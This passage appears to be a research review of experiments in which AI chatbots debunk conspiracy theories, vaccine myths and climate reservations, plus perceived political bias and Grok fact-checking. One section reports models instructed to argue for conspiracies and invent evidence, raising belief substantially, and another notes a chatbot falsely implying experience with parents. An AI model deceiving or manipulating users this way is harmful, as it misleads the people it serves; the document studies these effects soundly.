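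Other measures of how firmly people hold a belief predicted surprisingly little about how much it would change. In *Just the Facts*, people whose friends and family shared the theory changed their beliefs about as much as others did, and so did people who had heard many counterarguments before. People who thought those earlier counterarguments were weak changed their beliefs somewhat less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. They may have been harder to persuade in general, or they may have already heard the AI's arguments and found them poor.

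The researchers also asked people in the first experiment to explain their reactions. Those who had changed their minds mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Among the 474 who had not, common complaints were that the AI offered too little depth or evidence, or that it seemed biased or untrustworthy. An assistant can respond to the first complaint with better evidence, but the second is harder to answer because a suspicious user expects a biased source to offer more evidence. Motivated reasoning could also produce complaints of bias, so these explanations don't prove that suspicion kept people from changing their minds.

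### Whether people need to know it is an AI

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable difference in results when people were told they were talking to an "expert" instead of an AI, or when the researchers varied whether it wrote in a humanlike style. The study tested whether the dialogues work because people see a machine as neutral and accept from it what they would reject from a person. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, and the researchers did not say outright that the "expert" was human.

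The deception only partly worked. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people abandoned the study in the expert condition (47.5%) than in the AI condition (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

Boissin and colleagues included people who believed no conspiracy theory but held some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Their belief fell by 5 points, compared with 10 points for conspiracy theories. The study had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so a little of each fall may reflect people giving less extreme answers the second time. Because the two falls differed, results for theories about assassinations may not apply equally to every mistaken belief about science.

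On health topics, people may be warier of an AI than of a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot described either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist in training. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when the chatbot was labelled an AI and by 13.8 when it was labelled a person. Participants also thought the labelled AI was less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

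The measured gap between the human and AI labels may be too large, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were more suspicious in general, removing them made the human-label group easier to persuade, while equally suspicious people remained in the AI group. The researchers checked that the excluded people had similar ages, education and initial beliefs, but those checks don't measure suspicion. Still, this team, which shares no members with the one behind most of these experiments, also found that an openly labelled AI can weaken health-related conspiracy beliefs. The smaller effect found with the AI label is the relevant one here, since an honest assistant can't present itself as human.

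### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Beliefs about vaccines can become part of how people see themselves and their opponents. The closest tests of AI dialogues on beliefs of this kind involve conspiracy theories about Jews and elections. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory about Jews. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which published the study, campaigns against antisemitism and has an interest in the result, but the researchers registered their design and main predictions in advance.

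Participants either discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discussed working from home with it, or read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the label. The label alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points relative to the conversation about working from home, much like the AI that argued without evidence in *Just the Facts*. This comparison also helps to answer the objection that participants only said what the researchers wanted to hear, because the label made the researchers' opinion at least as obvious but lowered belief much less.

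Tailoring seems important because believers' reasons varied so much. The "Great Replacement" theory, for example, holds that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Of the claims people made in support of it, 60% came from only one participant each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them.

Some of the effect faded. Average belief was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 about five weeks later. By the researchers' measure of persistence, about half of the initial change remained, partly because belief in the control group had also fallen. The conversations were less effective among the most antisemitic quarter of participants, and they did not improve attitudes to Jews on average. But among the 266 people who started with unfavourable views of Jews, ratings rose by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the control group.

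Rabb and colleagues worry that some believers will see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy. They suggest countering this by being open about the chatbot's aims and instructions. In *Just the Facts*, disclosing the aim did no detectable harm, but nobody has shown that it reassures people who already suspect the chatbot's makers.

Results on elections are similar. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. AI conversations lowered their confidence in those claims more than either an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claims were wrong. Arguments that also appealed to participants' values worked no better than information alone. The strongest deniers changed their views most, but the most antisemitic participants in the ADL's study changed theirs least,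 so the two studies show no consistent pattern among extreme believers.

### Volunteers, and trust in official accounts

All of these people had agreed to take part in a study. Costello and colleagues paid theirs, which gave them a reason to read to the end, and only about 3% of eligible participants in the first experiment in *Just the Facts* did not give a final rating. A parent at home can close the window after the first sentence. Even paid participants seem to have some limit, since 5% of those assigned to a full conversation in the second experiment dropped out, compared with under 1% of those who received a single message.

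The most distrustful people may also never join a university's research panel. Participants in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than Americans overall, although neither characteristic clearly changed the effect. Costello and colleagues conceded in 2024 that few entrenched believers were likely to seek out a debunking chatbot. General-purpose assistants have an advantage because many people who believe vaccine myths already ask them about health.

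Losing confidence in a conspiracy theory is also different from gaining confidence in officials. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment had 472 participants and the second had 1,042. In each, AI conversations lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about something else.

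The dialogues did little to raise trust in the official explanation. In the Trump experiment, trust did not rise significantly, perhaps because officials had not yet explained much. In the Kirk experiment, it rose by 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but it was not significantly higher than among people who had only read a list of known facts. A parent could likewise stop believing that the CDC hid a link between vaccines and autism but still think the CDC is dishonest. Dropping that belief may be enough for the parent to decide to vaccinate, but the parent will be just as suspicious the next time an assistant cites the CDC.

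The Trump experiment also shows that an AI can reduce conspiracy belief when it has little evidence to give. Almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, so the AI used fewer facts than in conversations about older theories. It stressed how much nobody yet knew and asked what evidence would change the person's mind. This approach is useful for questions like the origin of COVID-19 in early 2020, when an assistant could have explained why secrecy was not proof of a plot without claiming to know where the virus came from.

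### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

The same methods can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans choose a theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. Chance could explain the difference in size between the two effects. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

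The truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but left it almost as effective at debunking them.

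Even with that instruction, the AI raised belief by 4.6 points on average. It could pick true but suggestive facts and leave out the context. A parent who wonders whether an assistant has hand-picked its studies therefore has a reasonable concern, and checking that each statement is accurate won't resolve it.

In the last experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence, and the results varied greatly. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, lowering belief by 14 points. Ordinary users would not normally give such instructions, so these results show what a company or a manipulator could do with a model rather than what it does by default.

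The first experiment also measured trust in generative AI, which is closer to legitimacy than belief is. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, and it rose by 0.37 points after an AI argued against a theory they found plausible. This is encouraging for assistants that disagree with their users, but the participants were undecided rather than committed to the theory. The experiment also had no comparison group that discussed something else, so any pleasant conversation with an AI might have produced the rise. Outside information can lower trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings that an AI was biased made people less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

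Trust rose even more, by 0.52, when the AI argued for the conspiracy. Those participants also found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger. This ranking is uncertain, because people rated the debunking AI slightly higher when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions. In the first experiment, participants judged the two AIs about equally unbiased, even though more than a quarter of the checkable claims made in favour of the conspiracies were false.

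## AI conversations compared with official health and climate materials

Most of the conspiracy experiments compared an AI conversation with a chat about something unrelated or with a short statement that the theory was wrong. A health agency that already has a good leaflet needs to know whether a chatbot would change more minds than the leaflet. Some distrustful parents may reject a leaflet because of who wrote it, and an assistant that offers the same facts might reach them.

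AI assistants often cite official agencies. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 298 conversations in which 149 American students used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccines and climate change. ChatGPT gave explanations in every conversation. It also appealed to expert agreement in 44% of the flu conversations and 92% of the climate ones, and cited official agencies in 39% and 60%, respectively. The students used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

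### The HPV vaccine trial

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and throat cancers. The vaccine works best before exposure, so doctors usually recommend it at about 11 or 12. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

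The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group received no message. Another had to spend at least three minutes reading HPV vaccine materials from their own country's health authorities, roughly 600 to 700 words long. These materials gave reasons as well as recommendations. The Canadian text, for example, explained that the vaccine protects against the virus types that cause 90% of cervical cancers.

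The other two groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade each parent to vaccinate, and gave it the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated most important about a week earlier. The "default" chatbot wrote in its usual style, often with bullet points, while the "conversational" one wrote at most three sentences per message.

The table shows how much each treatment raised parents' intention to vaccinate, in points, compared with no message.

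| Treatment | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 13.5 (d = 0.53) | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (d = 0.48) | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (d = 0.33) | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

By day 45, only the official materials still had a statistically significant effect. But the default chatbot's 3.7-point effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the 2.2-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that a short conversation is not much better than official materials, but only weak evidence that the materials' effect lasts longer. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, told Penn Engineering in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test".

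No treatment detectably increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. Only 82 parents reported a vaccination by day 45, so the estimates are very imprecise. The estimate for the default chatbot is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to odds three times as high. The treatments also had no detectable effect on parents' intentions about flu and COVID-19 vaccines or on their general hesitancy.

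Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the official materials and spent over a minute longer with it, but it was no more persuasive. The conversational chatbot was at first significantly less persuasive than the materials. It averaged 373 words per conversation, compared with 821 for the default version, and its three-sentence limit left little room for evidence. Costello and colleagues found that brevity did not reduce persuasion, perhaps because their AI mainly cut social material.

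One of the published conversations shows how an assistant might lose a suspicious parent's trust even when its medical facts are right. The default chatbot opened with "Many parents I've spoken with have questions about this vaccine", which implied experience it didn't have. Later, when the parent asked about side effects, it listed several and added that the CDC and WHO consider the vaccine safe and effective. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' responses and found them all accurate, but clinicians doing this kind of check look for medical errors rather than false claims about a chatbot's experience.

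### Who left, and what the trial could show about distrust

About 19% of the parents assigned to each chatbot didn't answer the main question afterwards, compared with 13% of those assigned to the official materials and 10% of those who received no message. Most of the difference came from parents who opened the second survey but didn't finish the conversation and the question after it.

Closing the window is the closest sign in this trial that a parent had decided an assistant wasn't worth consulting, but parents had other reasons to leave. Chatting takes more effort than reading, and some sessions ended before the chatbot had started. Parents who gave no answer were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general than those who answered, but both had the same average trust in public health agencies, 3.1 out of 5. That average combines all four groups, so it might not show if distrustful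 parents left only the chatbot groups.

Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. This works if the parents who left would have responded much like similar parents who stayed. If instead none of the parents who left had changed their minds, the default chatbot's immediate effect would shrink from 12 points to about 10, and the official materials' effect from 13.5 to about 12. Dropout probably makes the chatbots look slightly better than they were, but not by enough to change the main result.

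The researchers also tested whether 13 characteristics of parents, including political orientation, trust in AI, and COVID-19 vaccination status, changed the effects. None clearly did. They had asked about trust in public health agencies in the first survey but did not include it among the 13, so the trial does not show whether distrustful parents responded better to the chatbot than to the agency's own text.

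Even the tests the researchers ran could have missed large differences between groups. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference in the default chatbot's effect between two equal halves of the sample only if that difference was at least about 13 points, which is more than the chatbot's average effect. The trial could therefore have missed a chatbot that worked well on trusting parents and not at all on distrustful ones. The researchers didn't test whether the effect varied with trust, but they have published their data, so anyone could now run that test, although it would be just as imprecise.

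*Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, a survey of 1,356 people in the Netherlands, found that trust in the government on vaccination was by far the strongest predictor of vaccine scepticism, while general trust in government mattered much less. If researchers running such a trial asked only about trust in "the government", they could easily miss the parents they were looking for.

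### Other trials on vaccines

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a larger trial, reached much the same result. In October 2025, it recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Some talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, some read a CDC brochure, and the rest talked to the model about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI conversation about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and the differences between it and the AI conversation were not significant.

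In this trial, slightly more people abandoned the brochure (14%) than the AI conversation (12%), while only 5% abandoned the unrelated chat. People may have left because of the subject of vaccination rather than the chatbot. The AI conversation was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by over 30 points. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it suggests that a conversation may help a few people a great deal.

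Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a CDC brochure. Parents spent far longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, which may explain the difference.

For COVID-19 vaccines, the evidence on AI is more favourable on average but less favourable for distrustful users. *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* reports a trial in which 743 vaccine sceptics either read a myth-busting fact sheet or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet's effects on both were under 1.9%. The conversation and the fact sheet were about equally effective against common misinformation. Neither significantly changed broader scepticism about vaccines, and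 the reduction in refusal intentions diminished within a month.

In this trial, ChatGPT worked best on people who doubted that the vaccines were effective and had limited effect on those who mistrusted institutions. This is the most direct evidence so far on the distrustful parent, and it is discouraging. The capture model predicts this result, but the cause could be simpler. Data from vaccine trials can address doubts about effectiveness, but three messages about vaccines do little to address complaints about how drug companies and governments behave. The difference between these groups is also uncertain because the whole trial included only 743 people.

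### Trials with climate sceptics

AI conversations have worked better than the standard consensus message on climate change. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation about climate change and studied the 1,947 who had one. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%). Many participants did not reject the science but had other reservations, such as feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) or worrying about the economic cost of climate policies (8%).

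Participants talked to an AI about their reservation, about an irrelevant topic, or about an irrelevant topic before reading a message on the scientific consensus. Talking about the reservation significantly weakened people's conviction in it, but the consensus message did not. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation about the reservation had a larger effect, especially on willingness to make sacrifices. That conversation substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though less than those of Democrats and Independents. Party is a poor measure of trust in climate scientists, since many Republicans trust them.

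About 35% to 40% of the effect that Czarnek and colleagues found remained after a month. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland found less durable results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarises their effects as small, inconsistent and prone to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as completely gone after two weeks. Hornsey's team measured general scepticism about climate change, whereas Czarnek and colleagues measured the specific reservation each person had discussed. The effect of an argument against one specific reservation may well last longer than a general shift in attitude.

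Remshard and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, a web search. They let participants start the conversation, as ordinary users do, and didn't warn them that a test would follow. The 1,201 American participants were already concerned about climate change, and their task was to learn which personal actions cut emissions most. An AI supplied with climate facts and told to personalise its answers helped people rank the actions more accurately than no intervention did (d = 0.23). Their rankings were not significantly more accurate than those of people who searched the web, but they were more willing than the searchers to take high-impact actions. An AI without the added facts and instructions did not improve the rankings.

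The official texts in these trials varied a good deal in how much evidence they contained. The AI clearly did better than a consensus message, which consists mainly of a number. It only matched HPV materials, which explain what the virus does and how much cancer the vaccine prevents. The COVID-19 fact sheet did as well as ChatGPT on common myths, which it was written to address, but worse on people's own beliefs. An assistant seems to have the largest advantage when the official text lacks evidence or doesn't address the person's reason for doubt.

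### Why the results differ from those on conspiracy theories

The immediate effects in the HPV trial and the conspiracy dialogues were similar in size when measured in points. The default HPV chatbot raised intention by 12.1 points compared with no message, and the second conspiracy experiment of 2024 lowered belief by 12.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. Cohen's d was smaller in the HPV trial largely because parents' answers varied more. The conspiracy effect lasted for two months, but most of the HPV effect was gone within 15 days.

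One likely reason is that the HPV trial concerned an action. To get a child vaccinated, a parent has to book an appointment and perhaps persuade a partner or a reluctant teenager, while someone who stops believing in a plot doesn't have to do anything more. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study of cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which is far more trouble.

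Many of the parents' reasons were also not factual mistakes. They rated the importance of side effects at 70 out of 100, but gave nearly as much weight to vaccination being a family decision (68) and to their child not being sexually active (65). Not believing in vaccinations scored only 32. Although evidence can correct a false belief about side effects, it can't settle whether the decision belongs to the family.

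The chatbots also had less specific claims to answer. The model received one item from a standard list, such as "side effects", rather than each parent's own account, and had to ask for anything more. A leaflet can cover a short list of common worries fairly well, but not the varied claims behind conspiracy theories.

The length of the conversations probably explains less. They lasted three minutes, compared with about eight for the conspiracy dialogues, but parents sent the default chatbot more than four messages on average, compared with three in the conspiracy studies. In those studies, even a single tailored message produced most of the effect.

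Longer access may still help people act. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) describes a trial with 2,671 parents at schools in China, where most families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. Parents in the chatbot group could use it whenever they liked for two weeks. They were substantially more likely than the others to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. Nearly half of them consulted a health professional, compared with a fifth of the other group, according to the German broadcaster DW.

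The Chinese trial didn't compare the chatbot with written materials of similar quality, so it can't show that conversation made the difference. A researcher told DW that parents in the trial trusted the chatbot more when credible health institutions introduced it. A parent who thinks outside interests control those institutions would probably see the same introduction as a reason to distrust the chatbot.

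## How perceived political bias weakens an assistant's corrections

What people hear about an assistant beforehand can change how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured this by warning some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then having it correct one of their beliefs about economics. A parent who thinks an AI company protects drug makers is in a similar position, but suspects a commercial bias rather than a political one.

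### The experiment on party bias

The 2,144 participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They rated their agreement with one of these beliefs from 0 to 4 and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. DiGiuseppe and Robison told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without fabricating evidence.

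Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

- One group saw only a waiting screen.
- Another read that AI systems may have some biases despite their makers' efforts to reduce them.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and academic sources, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and X.
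- The last group read a stronger version of the party warning, with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference. The details about Altman did not clearly add anything either, since the two party warnings had similar effects.

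The warnings left most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact. But they were only a few sentences long, and someone who has distrusted AI companies for years might discount ChatGPT's arguments much more. The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and on people who trusted AI more or less beforehand, although the experiment could have missed modest differences.

The warnings also weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the participant's party. This is odd if people were reasoning carefully about bias. A Republican who thinks ChatGPT leans left has good reason to discount its case against tax cuts, but should find its case against rent control especially convincing, because the left tends to favour rent control. Perhaps participants didn't consider which side each argument helped, or the warning lowered their opinion of ChatGPT overall.

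DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted the words participants wrote in the conversation and had another model compare pairs of transcripts to judge who argued more and who was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning, with partisans defending their side against an opponent. But someone who has just read that a source is biased might also have good reasons to question it more closely. An assistant can at least answer an objection that a user types out, though a user who isn't paid to take part might leave instead.

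The stronger warning also reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future (d = −0.20) and their general trust in chatbots (d = −0.10). The average person who read it was less willing to use ChatGPT this way again than about 58% of people who read no warning. Willingness to hear a challenge again is close to legitimacy, so this is some of the most direct experimental evidence on how an assistant loses it. But everyone who read the warning also talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by the warning from any harm done by then being corrected by a source they had just learned to suspect.

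The experiment used one model and one short conversation, and its subject, economics, is more political than most science. A warning about party bias might matter less for questions that people regard as purely medical, though many Americans may no longer see vaccines that way.

### Declared purpose and hostile allegiance

In *Just the Facts*, telling people that an AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. That experiment was too small to rule out a 28% loss of persuasion, so it may not conflict with these results.

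If the difference is real, people may tolerate a declared aim to persuade but not a hostile allegiance. Most patients can see that a doctor wants to talk them out of smoking and don't hold it against her, because they assume she wants this for their sake and believes what she tells them. Someone loyal to the other side might make the same argument even if it were false. In the capture model, learning of a hostile allegiance raises c, the user's suspicion of capture, but learning of an aim to persuade doesn't necessarily raise it.

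The general warning fits this explanation, since a bias with no stated direction gives people little reason to think the AI is wrong about rent control in particular. But that warning also mentioned the companies' efforts to reduce bias, which made it more reassuring.

A direct test would randomly assign people with the same misconception to read that the AI will try to persuade them, that it favours their political opponents, both, or neither. If perceived allegiance causes the loss of persuasion, the notice about persuasion should have little effect by itself, and the notice about allegiance should reduce persuasion by about the same amount whether or not people read both. Judging by the precision of DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimates, the test would need roughly 1,000 people per group for a good chance of distinguishing a 28% loss of persuasion from a 14% loss.

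A study better suited to the distrustful parent would test corrections about vaccines from an assistant accused of loyalty to drug companies. Researchers would ask participants how much they trust health agencies before the conversation. A week later, participants would choose which assistant to ask about another health question, since that choice would reveal more about legitimacy than a rating does. Researchers could also vary who discloses the allegiance, because a company may lose less trust if it discloses an embarrassing connection itself than if its critics reveal it.

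### Where the impression of bias comes from

Part of the impression of political bias comes from assistants' answers. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, without showing them which model wrote which answer. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers to 18 of the 30 questions.

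Democrats noticed the slant too, so it can't be only a Republican grievance. Westwood and his colleagues also doubt that people were mistaking plain facts for politics, because most of the questions involved trade-offs between values. That also means their study is not evidence that assistants are biased about vaccines. But a user who correctly notices that an assistant leans left on taxes may reasonably wonder whether its other answers are biased too.

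The researchers also told the models to be neutral, which led to more ambivalent answers. People rated these answers as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). More ambivalence often improves an answer about taxes, but it would mislead people about vaccines and autism. An assistant could be balanced about values and firm about well-established facts. The study didn't test whether an assistant's balance on taxes would make a Republican more willing to believe it about vaccines.

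A later newspaper test suggests that the companies have handled this very differently. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports the Washington Post's results from June, based on questions modelled on the 2025 study. The model then behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

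Politicians and business leaders add to the impression of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has often called AI "woke" and that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, blames left-wing bias on "woke" training data. Trump has also called Anthropic a woke company of the radical left for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a news report from Taiwan. Prominent Democrats complain that models reproduce the racial and gender biases of the people who wrote their training data. These attacks may still persuade more people, since most participants who saw no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics.

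The politics of a company's owners are harder for an assistant to overcome because they are unrelated to how it answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison could show supporters of either party true and damaging facts about Altman's donations. Growing political donations by AI companies and their executives have also inspired a "QuitGPT" campaign among left-wing organisers. A user who objects to these donations may stop using an assistant even if its answers are accurate and fair.

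### The US order on "woke" AI

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Crowell, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

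The order was still in force in December 2026, as was the guidance for carrying it out from OMB, the White House budget office. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and let staff report outputs that break the principles. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than the politically charged order. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models. According to Harper, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language on 20 October 2026 and told them compliance was mandatory.

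The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has softened its version. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency's new contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, describes as the next step.

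Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). For example, the order's demand for scientific accuracy supports a plain answer that vaccines do not cause autism. But the order doesn't define "reliable information", so an official could cite the CDC's revised page as proof that the information is contradictory and demand a less certain answer.

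These rules cover only the models that agencies buy, though a company might prefer to train one model for everybody. A model that the Trump administration has approved as neutral might reassure some Republicans but worry Democrats. Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear that AI would start to lean right. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that an assistant's corrections are less effective with people in either party who believe it favours the other side.

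### Leaving for Grok

Someone who thinks ChatGPT is hostile can also try a different assistant. Grok is the obvious choice for many conservatives, because Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. It is built into his social network, X, where users can tag it beneath a post to ask whether the post is true.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than 1.5 million such requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI tool on X, from February to September 2025. They report that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both tools were available on X, so its overall audience can't explain the difference. People seem to choose between assistants along party lines, though the data can't show whether they had given up on a different assistant first.

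Asking Grok also doesn't mean relying on it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 requests from spring 2025 and found that 76.8% of users appeared only once. The requests were a random sample, so some of those users must have made other requests that it missed. Only 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify a claim, and 8.7% of the exchanges concerned health.

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers a little less often than they agree with one another. In an early version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared ratings of 100 posts. Grok's bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A newer version used 188 posts, and Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed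 with each other 59.3% of the time. Because fact-checkers disagree so often, agreeing with one is only weak evidence that a rating is accurate.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. Wack and Warren found more agreement in early 2026. They gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts on which Grok had reached a clear verdict. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, the model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Grok has done worse on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting.

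Grok does differ from its rivals on political values. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on issues in Sweden's 2026 election, scoring their positions from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour). Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that biographies of Republican politicians in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Grok writes, are on average to the right of Wikipedia's, while those of Democrats have about the same slant as Wikipedia's. But in the Washington Post's test, even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

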